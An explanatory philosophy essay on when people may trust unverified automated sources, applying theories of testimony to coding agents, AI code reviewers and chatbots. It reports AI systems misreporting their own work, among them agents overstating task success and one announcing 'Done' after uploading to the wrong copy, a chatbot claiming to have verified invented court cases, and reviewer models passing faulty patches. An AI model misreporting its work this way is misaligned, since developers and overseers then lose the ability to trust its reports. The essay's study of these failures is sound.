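# Trusting unverified automated sources, including AI systems that report on code or on other models

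## What it means to trust a source that nobody has checked

People take much of what they believe from sources they have never tested, such as strangers, reference books, thermometers and, more recently, AI systems. Philosophers study when such beliefs are reasonable in a field called the epistemology of testimony. Most of that work concerns human speakers, but the same question arises for automated sources. It has become a practical question in software, where AI models now write code, report on what they have written and review each other's work.

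A developer asks a coding agent (an AI program that edits files and runs commands on its own) to fix a bug in a web application. The agent reports that the bug is fixed and all tests pass. A second model reviews the patch (the proposed change to the code) and reports that it is sound. The developer has not run the tests or read the patch, and she has never measured how often either model's reports of this kind are correct. Is she justified in believing that the patch works, based only on these two reports?

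Reports like the agent's are often wrong in some respect. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 work reports from real sessions between developers and agents. They found that 37.24% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond what the agent's records supported. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong copy of the project, so the requested change never arrived. This came out only because the developer noticed that the original request still showed conflicts.

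Many teams now use a second model to check each patch because human reviewers are scarce, according to *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026). Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software runs such a check before every upload. They had three Claude models review 90 patches, each model at three effort settings. Of these patches, 55 were wrong even though they passed the ordinary tests, and at every setting the reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong ones. Whether 32 of the 55 were really wrong is open to some dispute, because the original request may not have called for the behaviour that the patch lacked.

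### The terms

A *source* is anything whose outputs a user can take to mean that something is true, such as a person, a fuel gauge, a compiler, or an AI model. Calling a model a source does not imply that it has beliefs or intentions. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) likewise treats model outputs as testimony-like inputs to a person's reasoning and leaves open what, if anything, lies behind them.

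Some philosophers would divide this category further. Petruzella (2026), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, uses an older distinction between an informant, whom people can challenge and whose retractions matter, and a mere source of information such as a thermometer, which people can only calibrate. In his view, most people treat chatbots as informants. Lackey (2017), in *Norms of Credibility*, argues against the main proposals for applying different standards of belief to persons and things. The wide definition takes no side on either matter. It also avoids a long dispute about what counts as testimony, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* surveys. One influential definition requires a testifier to have the competence or authority to state the thing truly and to offer the statement as evidence, which a gauge cannot do. On another, an act of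 communication counts as testimony from the hearer's side if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey the information.

*Reliability* is the chance that a source's report on a given kind of question is true. It depends on the mix of cases the source is given as well as on how the source judges them. Across all nine combinations of model and effort in the experiment by Shen and colleagues, the reviewers accepted 290 wrong patches and 288 correct ones, so an acceptance was right about half the time. But the researchers had deliberately stocked the sample with wrong patches. By their count, only about one in six of the patches that pass the ordinary tests for this software is wrong, and at that rate the same reviewing behaviour would make an acceptance right nearly nine times in ten.

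A source is *unverified* for a user who has no evidence of its reliability that is independent of the source itself. An unverified source may be reliable or unreliable. The philosopher David James Barnett gives the example of a fuel gauge that is accurate, though its owner has no reason to think so (*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, 2013). The same model can be unverified for a developer and well verified for a colleague who has kept a log of its mistakes. A source with a known bad record is not unverified, because the user has evidence that it is unreliable.

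The category of unchecked sources has no sharp boundary. Anyone who has read the 37% figure knows something about coding agents as a class, and so a little about the one she is using. Cases where the user has nothing at all to go on are probably rarer than philosophers' examples suggest.

A belief is *justified* when it is reasonable for a person to hold it, given the information she has. A justified belief can be false, and a lucky guess can be true without being justified. *Trusting* a report, as Barnett uses the word, means believing what a source says because it says so, without other good reason to believe it. If the developer reruns the tests and sees them pass, she believes what the agent reported, but she is no longer trusting its report.

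### Believing, leaning and acting

Trust in this sense is all-or-nothing belief, and that is only one of the things a person can do with a report.

She can also let the two reports shift her confidence. Suppose she thought it 60% likely that the patch works, and after reading them she thinks it 75% likely. She has given the reports some weight without coming to believe them. A rule against trusting unverified sources, read strictly, does not forbid this. Barnett thinks ignoring the reports completely would be a mistake unless she had reason to think the source no better than chance.

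She can also act on the report. She might install the patch on a test server, where a failure would waste only five minutes, without having decided whether it works. Or she might believe the patch is fine but refuse to put it into the payment system without a human review, because even a small chance of error is too risky there. So her conduct is a poor guide to what she believes. Yang and colleagues cite a similar caution from earlier work on programming assistants: accepting or relying on a tool's output is not enough to show that a developer trusts it.

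### Four kinds of report

The subject of a report matters too. Many reports are about the outside world rather than the source itself, such as a report that the tank is full, that the new version of a library has dropped a function, or that the server is rejecting connections.

Other reports concern the source's own reliability. For example, an agent might report that it rarely makes mistakes with database code. Accepting that a source is reliable based on its own report is called *self-verification*. Barnett gives the example of a puzzle island where some inhabitants always answer correctly, some always incorrectly and some at random. A visitor asks a man which sort he is and believes him when he says he is the truthful sort.

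The agent's message in the opening case falls outside both groups because it reports on the source's own work. Such reports mix claims about the world ("225 tests passed", which can be checked against a log) with claims about what the source has achieved ("Done"). In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had made and then conceded when challenged, Yang and colleagues classed 69.3% as overstating the success of the task, sometimes alongside real edits and test results. The agent does not claim to be reliable in general, but anyone who believes a long run of such reports will end up with a flattering picture of it.

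A source's reports on its own reliability, work, or states are all *self-reports*. Petruzella sorts the reports on states further, into expressions of uncertainty about an answer, a preference not to write something, interest in a problem, and conscious experience. People tend to treat a model's expressions of uncertainty as useful data and to dismiss its expressions of conscious experience.

The last kind of message is the *oversight report*, in which a reviewer reports on another source's work or reliability. One example is a model's estimate of how often a second model misreports its results. Reviewers need not be stronger than the systems they review. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) studies weak models that audit the work of strong coding agents, and finds that a larger parameter count does not consistently predict better review.

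Oversight reports and statements about one's own reliability are both guidance on how far to rely on some source, so they are easy to confuse. But only in the second does a source assess itself, which is what makes self-verification look so plainly bad. The islander who vouches for himself is both the source in question and the one answering, whereas the reviewer that passes the agent's patch is a different model from the agent. The developer has still checked neither model, so in that respect she is no better placed with the reviewer than with the agent.

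Taking the islander's word may be wrong because nobody has verified him, and the reviewer's verdict would then have the same defect. If the problem is instead that he is speaking about himself, the verdict may not share it. Barnett raises this question about people and instruments, and only with respect to a source's reliability. Applying it to AI reviewers, and to reports on a source's own work, is an inference from his discussion.

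### Credulism and incredulism

Whether it is ever all right to trust an unverified source is a more basic question than the question of scope. *Credulism* is the view that one can sometimes be justified in trusting a source without prior justification to believe it reliable. *Incredulism* is the view that one always needs such prior justification. These definitions are Barnett's, and he sides with the incredulists.

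Credulism is the weaker claim because "sometimes" allows for conditions, such as the absence of any sign of trouble. A credulist can also hold that nobody should take a source's word about its own reliability. In the opening case, a credulist could say that the developer may believe the tests pass simply because the agent reported it and nothing suggests otherwise. An incredulist would reply that she first needs some reason to think the agent gets such things right. Neither view implies that the tests passed or that they failed.

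The incredulist asks for "prior" justification, meaning justification that does not depend on the testimony it is supposed to support, rather than justification that came earlier in time. If the agent told the developer last week that its reports are accurate, she already has that assurance, but it still rests on the agent's word.

These positions come from a much older dispute. David Hume wrote in 1748 that we trust witnesses only because experience has shown us that what people report usually matches the facts. Thomas Reid answered in 1764 that trust in what others tell us is innate and strongest in childhood, before experience restrains it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* traces the modern names for the two sides to a 1973 paper by C. A. J. Coady. *Reductionists* follow Hume in holding that the justification we get from testimony reduces to perception,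 memory and inference, so a hearer needs positive reasons to think the testimony reliable. *Anti-reductionists* follow Reid in holding that a hearer has a right to believe what she is told unless she has reason to doubt it.

Roughly, then, incredulists stand with Hume and credulists with Reid. The fit is loose, and in a few places it matters:

- Reductionists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines them, want reasons that do not ultimately rest on testimony of any kind. Incredulism as stated does not say where the prior justification must come from. Another person's well-supported word about the agent might do.
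- Reductionists disagree over what the reasons must show. For the global sort, it is that testimony in general tends to be true. For the local sort, it is that this speaker is reliable on this occasion, which is much closer to what a developer would want to know about a particular model.
- Some philosophers hold a mixed view, on which adults need positive reasons and small children do not. By the letter of Barnett's definition that makes them credulists, since it allows someone to trust without prior justification.

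Few people still hold Hume's view in full. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of those who now require positive reasons for trusting testimony don't require each hearer to have enough past observations to infer that the testimony is reliable.

"Reductionism" has a second meaning in the literature on epistemically circular arguments, which defend the reliability of a source with premises that rest on that same source. There, a reductionist thinks that the fault in such arguments is nothing more than the fault of trusting an unverified source. Barnett is a reductionist in this sense, and he warns readers not to confuse it with the view about testimony. From here on, this report uses the word only for the view about testimony.

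### The broad ban and the narrow ban

Suppose that some rule against trusting unverified sources is correct. It could take a "broad" or a "narrow" form, though these terms are not standard.

The *broad ban* forbids trusting an unverified source on any matter. Incredulism implies it. The *narrow ban* forbids trusting an unverified source only on matters concerning itself. A credulist has to reject the broad ban but can accept the narrow one. Petruzella describes and criticises the habit of accepting what a chatbot outputs about history or law while dismissing what it outputs about its own experience. People with this habit may already be following something like the narrow ban, although he does not put it in these terms.

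Both the broad and the narrow ban forbid the developer to trust the agent's report that its own repair is finished. Only the broad ban forbids her to trust the agent's report that a library has removed a function, or the second model's verdict on the patch.

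## Whether a machine's word deserves trust by default

Anyone who rejects the broad ban has to explain why it is ever reasonable to trust a source without prior evidence about it. Credulists have four main arguments. They had human speakers in mind, so applying an argument to chatbots and coding agents is an inference, except where a named author does so.

### The right that credulists defend

The most careful statement of default trust is in Fricker's *Against Gullibility* (1994), which sets out to refute it. Fricker describes a "presumptive right" to trust, under which a hearer may assume without evidence that a speaker is trustworthy, unless special circumstances defeat the assumption. A hearer who is asked why she believes something then need only answer that someone told her so.

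Fricker then sets out what such a right must contain. A speaker is trustworthy about a statement if she is sincere in making it and competent on the matter. Competence here means that if she sincerely asserted the statement, it would be true. A defeater is strong evidence the hearer already has that the speaker is not trustworthy in this sense. The hearer has no duty to look for defeaters, Fricker reasons, because constantly watching for them would already be assessing the speaker, which the right is meant to excuse her from doing.

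Pritchard (2004), in *The Epistemology of Testimony*, describes a "restricted" credulism in which the right to trust by default covers only some beliefs, and he leaves open which ones. A restricted credulist can demand independent support for a witness's testimony in a murder trial and still think that a child may simply believe its parents. She could also extend the right to a few kinds of machine but not to the rest.

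### What people would lose without it

Few people who believe the earth is round have seen it from space. They rely on textbooks, and on photographs they take to be genuine because somebody told them so. Pritchard uses this example to show how much people depend on testimony. If every belief that rests on testimony also needed support from something other than testimony, most of what people believe would lack that support. Graham, in *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*, calls this the paucity-of-evidence argument, because people have too little first-hand evidence to replace their trust in what others tell them.

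Fricker sets out the argument for a presumptive right to trust in steps. People often gain knowledge from what others tell them, but a hearer cannot, in general, independently confirm that a given speaker is trustworthy. So people could gain knowledge this way only if hearers had a presumptive right to trust speakers, and therefore they have one. Fricker disputes the claim that hearers cannot confirm a speaker's trustworthiness. She agrees that nobody could show testimony as a whole to be reliable without relying on testimony, since small children acquire their language and their picture of the world by simple trust. But a hearer needs only grounds for trusting one speaker about one thing, and can often get these from the speaker's record, manner and circumstances.

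Independent confirmation is even easier with machines than with people. A developer can rerun the tests that an agent reported as passing. A laboratory can ask a model a thousand questions with known answers, which nobody can do with a stranger giving directions. People would also lose less by not trusting machines by default than by not trusting each other. A person who gave up every belief that rests only on unchecked AI output would keep her native language and nearly all her geography. She would lose more by giving up gauges, calculators and compilers, but she has usually heard from teachers, manufacturers or other users that these work. Default trust in people, together with what they say about machines, would therefore justify most of the trust she places in machines.

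That may change. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that AI partly or fully generates about 9% of published US news articles, and readers cannot easily identify and disregard them. Pritchard also discusses a version of default trust that covers only the beliefs people acquire early in their intellectual development. A child who learns from a chatbot why the sky is blue acquires such a belief from a machine. Even then, the argument would show only how much people stand to lose. Pritchard remarks that leading to scepticism is hardly an objection to a view, since the scepticism could be warranted.

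### Reid's two dispositions

Reid gave a reason to expect that trust will usually turn out well. In *An Inquiry into the Human Mind*, he wrote that God gave people an innate tendency to believe what others tell them, which he called the principle of credulity, and a matching tendency to tell the truth, which he called the principle of veracity. He thought that people tell the truth unless something tempts them to lie, and that even a great liar tells the truth far more often than he lies.

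Modern credulists justify default trust in testimony by appealing to society rather than divine providence. According to Patrizio (2024), in *Testimonial liberalism and the balance of epistemic goals*, Graham has argued in later papers that people absorb a norm of telling the truth and often follow it even when lying would benefit them. Hearers also catch many lies, which makes lying less attractive.

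The credulity half of Reid's account applies easily to machines. People readily respond to conversational software as if it were a person, a tendency computer scientists call the ELIZA effect, after an early chatbot. The veracity half is harder to apply, because Reid thought falsehood needs a motive, and a language model can output a falsehood without one. Developers can still train a model to give mostly accurate answers, but that accuracy is limited to one version of the model and some range of questions, and the next update may change it.

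People tend to believe what they are told, but they become more cautious when a speaker hesitates or has an odd manner. This check suits human speakers. In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) considered whether people could sort true from false AI output in a similar way, and found it unknown whether AI systems give away falsehoods as people do. Iizuka added that the ELIZA effect might get in the way, since a user who half-consciously takes the software for a person will watch for the wrong signs.

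### Burge on intelligible messages

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* counts Burge among the first to defend a non-reductionist view of testimony. He argues that a hearer who understands a sentence that somebody presents as true may accept it unless she has stronger reasons not to. If the sentence makes sense, that is a sign that it comes from a rational source, and a rational source, as such, tends to present truths. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* finds two default rights central to this reasoning: the hearer may rely on her own understanding of the message, and she may rely on the rationality of its source. Neither right comes from experience, although experience can overturn both.

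Burge calls a right of this sort an entitlement. According to *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of his essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a person has a justification, in Burge's sense, when she can cite good reasons for her belief. She can have an entitlement without being able to cite any reasons, and even without having the concept of evidence. Burge disagrees here with Fricker, who thinks that a person knows something only if she can defend her belief in it.

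Burge's 1998 paper *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* extends his account to computer-aided proofs, in which a program may work through more steps than a mathematician could check by hand. Such a program might qualify as a rational source, or at least as an extension of one, because people wrote the rules it follows and can show that each rule draws only true conclusions from true premises. A compiler produces its error messages in a similar way, by following rules that people wrote.

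A chatbot's sentences are intelligible because a language model learns to continue text in ways that resemble what people have written, so its output makes sense whether or not it is true. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus gives an example from his own exchanges with ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of papers use. ChatGPT produced a fluent sentence saying that the thesis is named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The thesis's name alone is enough to show that Popper and Lewis are wrong.

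A defender of Burge might reply that the people who wrote the training text were rational. They were, but none of them presented the model's sentence as true. The defender might also say that knowing a message came from a language model is itself a reason not to accept it on sight. Oddly, a reader who mistakes a machine-written article for a journalist's work would then keep her entitlement to believe it, while a reader who knows its source would lose hers. Burge could probably accept that, since what a person may believe often depends on what she has reason to doubt.

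### Speakers who answer for what they say

When a friend says "I promise you, the shop is open", she gives you evidence about the shop and also takes responsibility for what she says. On the assurance view, which Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) describe in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, every act of telling is somewhat like this. The speaker guarantees what she says, and the hearer's justification comes from that relationship. They also discuss Paul Faulkner's account, on which the hearer depends on the speaker and expects this dependence to move the speaker to be honest. A speaker who lets the hearer down risks losing her credibility and, with it, other benefits of being trusted.

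Álvarez and Espinosa deny that a machine can take this role. They draw on Bernard Williams, who observed in 1973 that a person can assert what she does not believe without anything being wrong with her mind, whereas a machine whose output departs from its normal inner state has broken down. A driver whose speedometer fails has not been betrayed. Álvarez and Espinosa conclude that even the label "quasi-testimony" is theoretically inadequate for the outputs of generative AI, because they come from information processing outside the norms that people hold each other to.

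A model can output the words of an assurance. Magnus describes two lawyers who cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real. It replied that it had double-checked and that they were in legal databases, which it had no way of consulting. The judge fined the lawyers.

Someone else might vouch for the machine, as when a company guarantees its code-reviewing software. A developer who relies on that guarantee is trusting the company, which is presumably vouching for the product's general performance, not the soundness of a particular patch. An incredulist can accept the company's word that the software is reliable as prior justification, so the guarantee does not support trusting the software by default.

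### The charge of gullibility

Incredulists also object that default trust would permit bootstrapping. Fricker has a simpler objection. She calls the presumptive right to trust "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating", because people often lie or make honest mistakes. She argues that if a significant share of things of one kind lack some feature, nobody should conclude that a thing has it merely because it is of that kind. So nobody should conclude that a statement is true merely because someone asserted it.

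Her alternative to the right is milder than the slogan suggests. In her view, hearers should stay alert to the speaker, but they don't have to vet him as an intelligence service would, and much of their alertness can be unconscious. They may assume he is sincere until they see any sign of duplicity. They may also assume he is competent on subjects where people are nearly always right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast, or a familiar object in front of them. On harder subjects, hearers need to know something about the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

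Patrizio illustrates the objection with an example. Early in the 2020 pandemic, Tracy reads in an anonymous blog post that the pandemic is a hoax to cover the installation of 5G stations, and she believes it. She has no other evidence for or against it, so default trust seems to license her belief, but the belief still looks gullible.

Credulists have several replies. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson hold that hearers have an innate capacity to monitor what they are told for signs of deception or incoherence. Graham adds that social norms keep speakers honest. Patrizio changes the standard of comparison. He imagines Randy, whose slow and perfect method has given him one true belief, and Pete, whose looser method has given him a hundred beliefs, 99 of them true. Pete seems to be doing better, so a policy's merit must depend on how many truths it yields as well as on how rarely it goes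 wrong. Patrizio also holds that a hearer can lose her right to believe if she ought to have had doubts, even if she had none. This would make the credulist's policy more reliable than its critics suppose.

Fricker's rule counts heavily against trusting coding agents by default. Given the share of faulty work reports that Yang and colleagues found, nobody should conclude that a report is wholly accurate merely because an agent produced it. A single claim is more likely to be accurate than a whole report, since one false claim makes the report inaccurate. Patrizio's extra condition also counts against default trust, because a developer who works with these agents every day arguably ought to know that their reports often contain errors.

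The credulist replies fare unevenly. Social norms do not restrain a model, and the manner of its output gives little away. That leaves the user's ability to judge the content, and Iizuka has a simple model of what this could achieve. Let *a* be the chance that an output is true, and *b* the chance that the user sorts it correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. Then the chance that something she believes is true is

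*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If 60% of the outputs are true and she sorts them correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of what she believes will be true. So a mediocre source can be useful to someone with good judgment. But if she cannot judge the content at all, *b* is one half and only 60% of what she believes will be true, the same as if she believed everything. A developer who has not read a patch is in nearly the same position. Nobody had measured how well people sort chatbot outputs, so Iizuka does not offer the calculation as proof that people can safely learn from chatbots.

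Patrizio's standard seems more favorable to machines, since a chatbot supplies truths faster than any friend could, but a chatbot also supplies errors faster. How many errors a person should accept to get the extra truths seems to depend on how she will use the information.

### Testimony, instrument reading or something else

Reid, Burge and the assurance theorists all appeal to features of speakers, so it matters whether a machine counts as a speaker. Most accounts of testimony require the speaker to have a belief, an intention or responsibility, and their defenders usually conclude that machines cannot testify. Iizuka describes one exception, Billy Wheeler, whose test for testimony is whether a thing can deceive or withhold information as the situation demands. Wheeler thinks some machines pass this test, but Iizuka doubts that widely available chatbots do.

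Perhaps the output of an AI system is more like a thermometer reading. Ernest Sosa's theory of instruments, which Iizuka takes as his starting point, sets two conditions for a justified belief based on an instrument. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is, such as a run of good results or another person's recommendation. The second condition is close to incredulism, so anyone who treats chatbots as instruments and accepts Sosa's theory has to reject default trust in them.

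Ori Freiman argues that chatbot output fits neither the category of testimony nor that of instrument readings. Chatbots lack what it takes to testify, in his view, but theories of instruments don't account for outputs that are sentences with their own content. He and Boaz Miller have described AI output as "quasi-testimony", and he has since proposed a separate category of "technology-based" beliefs. Iizuka objects that this new category was still only a sketch, without conditions under which a technology-based belief would be justified. Until those conditions are supplied, the category doesn't settle whether AI output deserves trust by default.

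Iizuka would classify the belief by how the user regards the output. If a developer reads "all tests pass" and believes that all tests pass, she takes the output at face value and regards the agent as a testifier. If she has noticed that the agent prints this line whenever it finishes, and concludes only that it has finished, she regards it as an instrument. The proposal describes what people do with chatbots better than a single label would. By itself, it is not enough to determine when they should take an output at face value, because regarding a thing as a testifier does not make its output more likely to be true.

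The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) recommends treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without revising the concept of testimony to fit them, much as scientists use one thing as a model for reasoning about another. This leaves open whether the analogy holds for default trust. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) applies the standard theories of testimony directly and concludes that language models are not credible as ordinary testifiers on either reductionist or anti-reductionist views, though they can be credible experts under the right conditions.

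### Why models do not inherit trust from instruments or experts

Scientists routinely trust instruments and colleagues without checking each result. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) thinks neither kind of trust is justified for deep learning models, which learn from data by adjusting the weights in a many-layered network.

People can trust some instruments because a physical process links them directly to what they measure. In a Geiger counter, a charged particle passing through a gas frees an electron, which frees more electrons, and the cascade produces a charge that the device detects. Under the right conditions, this has to happen. Users can rely on such instruments without understanding them, as astronomers did with telescopes before anyone could explain well how lenses work. A deep learning model has no such direct link to its subject, since its output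 is a mathematical function of whatever input it gets.

Scientists can trust other instruments, such as computer simulations, on the basis of theory. They know which equations a simulation solves, why the solution method works and where it stops working. But they can inspect every weight in a deep learning model and still not know what general principles it follows or where those principles fail.

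Trust in experts depends on somebody being able to examine their reasons. A physicist may accept a theorem on a mathematician's word, but only because the proof exists and other mathematicians can check it. Duede argues that people cannot evaluate a model's reasons in that way, even if it has them. He also thinks a good test score is not enough, because models that score equally well can behave very differently in use, and in many fields unusual cases are too common and too varied for a test set to cover.

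Duede still holds that scientists can be justified in relying on the models, but on new grounds that come partly from experimenting on the models themselves. On his argument, trust in the models has to be earned instead of inherited. Coding agents complicate this a little, because a failing test changes the log, and the log normally affects what the agent reports, so there is a causal path from the world to the report. But the last part of that path runs through the neural network, and the report can still be wrong, as it was when the agent reported "Done" after uploading to the wrong copy of a project.

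### When the usual checks stop working

People who trust a source by default believe it unless they notice a reason for doubt, so this trust is only as safe as their ability to notice such reasons. Magnus examines five ways people ordinarily decide whether to believe something they read online. He believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock, and he asks whether he could trust a chatbot even that much.

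People judge a source by its authority, its style and the plausibility of what it says. Magnus holds that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it has only a model of discourse and no concern for truth. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, but a chatbot trained on expert prose can write that way without the knowledge. Checking plausibility still helps to rule out absurd claims, but it gives little reason to believe the rest.

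People also calibrate, checking a source on what they already know before trusting it on what they don't. But ChatGPT could answer well about inductive risk, a topic in the philosophy of science, and then go badly wrong about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. Finally, people compare several sources. According to Magnus, asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, leaves a user little better off than asking once. He wonders why a user who also consults traditional sources needs the chatbot.

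Magnus concludes that familiar methods do not show how to trust a chatbot, but he doesn't claim to have proved that nobody can. Some of his evidence is dated. His thesis example worked with ChatGPT 3.5 through 2023, and a chatbot that cannot look anything up is a poor guide to an agent that searches files and runs tests. The point about style has aged least, because better models write at least as fluently when they are wrong. This is awkward for credulists, who tell people to believe what they are told unless something seems wrong, because fluent writing makes errors harder to notice.

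### Pritchard's case against trusting generative AI

*Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026), published more than twenty years after Pritchard's survey of credulism, distinguishes trust in persons from trust in objects and argues that generative AI deserves neither.

Pritchard's argument about persons depends on the condition that a trustworthy informant presents what she believes to be true. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she says, but a pupil who discovered that she did not believe it would feel betrayed. Pritchard holds that generative AI differs from the teacher because it does not understand its own output, so it can neither believe nor disbelieve it, and in this respect is more like a thermometer than a liar. He acknowledges some disagreement about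 whether such systems understand anything.

The argument about objects depends on safety. Pritchard calls an outcome safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. A probable outcome can be unsafe. A parachute might open 99% of the time and yet come close to failing on every jump, and nobody should trust it. Likewise, a person who believes her lottery ticket has lost, purely because the odds were long, is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know it has lost because she could easily have been wrong. She would know if she had read the result in a respected newspaper. Pritchard thinks appropriate reliance and knowledge both require safety.

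He then argues that generative AI is reliable but unsafe. It sometimes makes up facts and sources, and it usually withdraws them at once when a user objects. To Pritchard this suggests what Johan Fredrikzon calls "epistemic indifference" rather than confusion or deceit: training usually produces accuracy, but nothing in the system ensures it. He also points to image-describing models that succeed on one picture and fail on another that looks identical to a human. If false answers can come this easily, then trusting the true ones does not give a user knowledge. She can still gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if she checks its output. Pritchard limits this conclusion to current generative systems, though he doubts that agents built on them will avoid the problem.

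The argument is weakest where it moves from the unreliability of the source to the unreliability of a single answer. A model may easily go wrong about obscure court cases, but this does not show that it could easily have gone wrong about the capital of France. Perhaps the model is less like a parachute that comes close to failing on every jump than like a store of parachutes in which most are sound and a few are duds. Pritchard could answer that a user who cannot tell them apart might easily have picked a dud. Whether the user's belief is safe then depends on whether its basis is described broadly, as "the model's output", or more narrowly, as "the model's output on a question like this".

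Even if the argument succeeds, it does not settle the dispute between credulists and incredulists, because credulism concerns justified belief, which can fall short of knowledge, as the belief about the lottery ticket plausibly does. Pritchard's view is also stricter than incredulism. He grants that generative AI is generally reliable, but on his view a user would gain no knowledge by trusting it even if she had a log showing that it had been highly accurate, which is the prior evidence an incredulist asks for. Marchal and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They hold that a system can yield justified outputs without understanding anything, so long as it reliably tracks the truth, and they want AI agents to earn trust by demonstrating competence.

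### What carries over to machines

An argument for default trust can rest on what speakers are like or on the position hearers are in. Burge and the assurance theorists base their arguments on the speaker. Burge's argument extends to proof programs and perhaps to compilers, but not to a language model's free text. The assurance argument does not apply to machines at all, and Reid's applies only where somebody has made a particular model's output tend to be true.

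Arguments about the hearer's position apply more readily to machines. One is that we risk losing too much knowledge if we accept incredulism. Graham also reports the argument that incredulism requires ordinary people to be too sophisticated. A seven-year-old who reads a wall thermometer seems justified in thinking that it is cold outside, although she could say nothing about the reliability of thermometers, and it makes no difference here that the source is a machine. In his 2004 paper, Pritchard found this objection unpersuasive even for human testimony, because a person can have supporting grounds without reasoning through them.

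Resting the case for default trust on the hearer does not distinguish sources that deserve trust from those that don't. A fortune cookie also presents intelligible sentences as true. To explain why anyone may believe a thermometer and not the cookie, a credulist needs some fact about thermometers. Fricker's treatment of competence shows what kind of fact this might be. People may take each other's word about what they had for breakfast because people are nearly always right about that. Similar defaults could hold for a compiler that reports a missing bracket, or for a given model on elementary geography. But a credulist could not simply apply the human defaults to machines. People are good judges of whether they have a headache, but this gives no reason to presume that a model's reports about its inner states are accurate.

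A user who knows that compilers are nearly always right about brackets has prior justification for trusting them, and no incredulist will object. The two sides disagree about the user who doesn't know this. Graham's classification of theories of justification helps explain why. For a reliabilist, her ignorance need not count against her if the way she forms the belief tends to produce truths. Fricker thinks it does count against her, because the user could not defend the belief if challenged.

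Graham defends a more modest default, a "weak" principle on which understanding what a speaker presents as true always gives a hearer some justification for believing it, though this may not be enough even when nothing counts against the claim. He states the principle for speakers, and applying it to software is a further step. If that step is sound, the developer may treat the agent's message as one reason to think that the patch works, but she would need something more before she could justifiably believe it.

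## The argument that trust needs prior evidence of reliability

The main argument for incredulism concerns a motorist who trusts her fuel gauge and, just by trusting it, gathers what looks like proof that it works.

### Roxanne's ten days

Barnett uses the example of an accurate but unverified fuel gauge belonging to Roxanne, a motorist Jonathan Vogel introduced in 2000. She can't see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently, so the gauge is her only evidence of how much fuel she has.

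On the first day the gauge reads "full", and Roxanne believes that the tank is full. The reading matches what she believes about the fuel level, so she infers that the gauge was right. On the second day it reads "¼", and she believes that the tank is a quarter full and again counts the reading as correct. After eight more days of this, she has counted ten correct readings out of ten and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

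This is *bootstrapping*, which means inferring that a source is reliable from a track record scored by trusting the source's own reports. Most philosophers think it gives Roxanne no justification for her conclusion, even though the conclusion is true. A gauge with a loose needle would also have scored ten out of ten, because she never compared a reading with anything except the belief it had given her. An odd sequence of readings might have been evidence against the gauge, but Titelbaum rules this out in *Tell Me You Love Me* by supposing that her brother drives the car or adds fuel each day before she looks, so no sequence would seem odd.

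Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, which in its simplest form is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge, eyesight, deduction and induction are all reliable, so a simple reliabilist seems bound to approve everything she does. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. Credulists hold a theory of this kind about justified belief.

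Incredulists say Roxanne's mistake was to believe the gauge on Day One. Barnett calls their demand for prior justification "credibility requires apparent reliability", and he finds it attractive even apart from bootstrapping. An unreliable gauge may easily be wrong about today's fuel level. If Roxanne has no evidence about whether her gauge is reliable, it is hard to see how she could be entitled to dismiss the possibility that it is unreliable and its reading is wrong.

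### From one reading to a reliable gauge

Credulists could answer that Roxanne was justified on Day One and went wrong later. Barnett's argument is meant to show how hard it is to find the place. It runs as follows:

1. On Day One, Roxanne is justified in believing that the tank is full.
2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was right that day.
3. If so, she is justified in believing that it made no errors in the ten days.
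4. If so, she is justified in believing that it is reliable.
5. Therefore, she is justified in believing that it is reliable.

An incredulist rejects premise 1. A credulist who accepts premise 1 has to reject one of the three "if" premises or accept the conclusion. Restricting credulism to a few favoured sources doesn't help much, because someone could keep the same kind of ten-day record for any of them.

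**The gauge was right today.** If the tank is full and the gauge reads "full", it follows logically that the gauge is right. Anyone who wants to block Roxanne's reasoning at this step must therefore reject some principle about what people may believe when they can see that one claim follows from another. Barnett distinguishes two such principles.

The stronger one, *deductive transmission*, holds that someone who justifiably believes one thing, and can tell that it entails another, may infer the second from the first. This has well-known counterexamples. Suppose you see that a wall is red. It follows that the wall isn't a white one with a red light shining on it. But you can't establish this from the wall's colour, since a white wall under a red light would look the same to you.

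*Deductive closure* requires only that you have some justification, from any source, for what follows from your justified beliefs. The wall example doesn't refute it, because you may already have had other grounds for thinking that nobody was playing tricks with the lighting.

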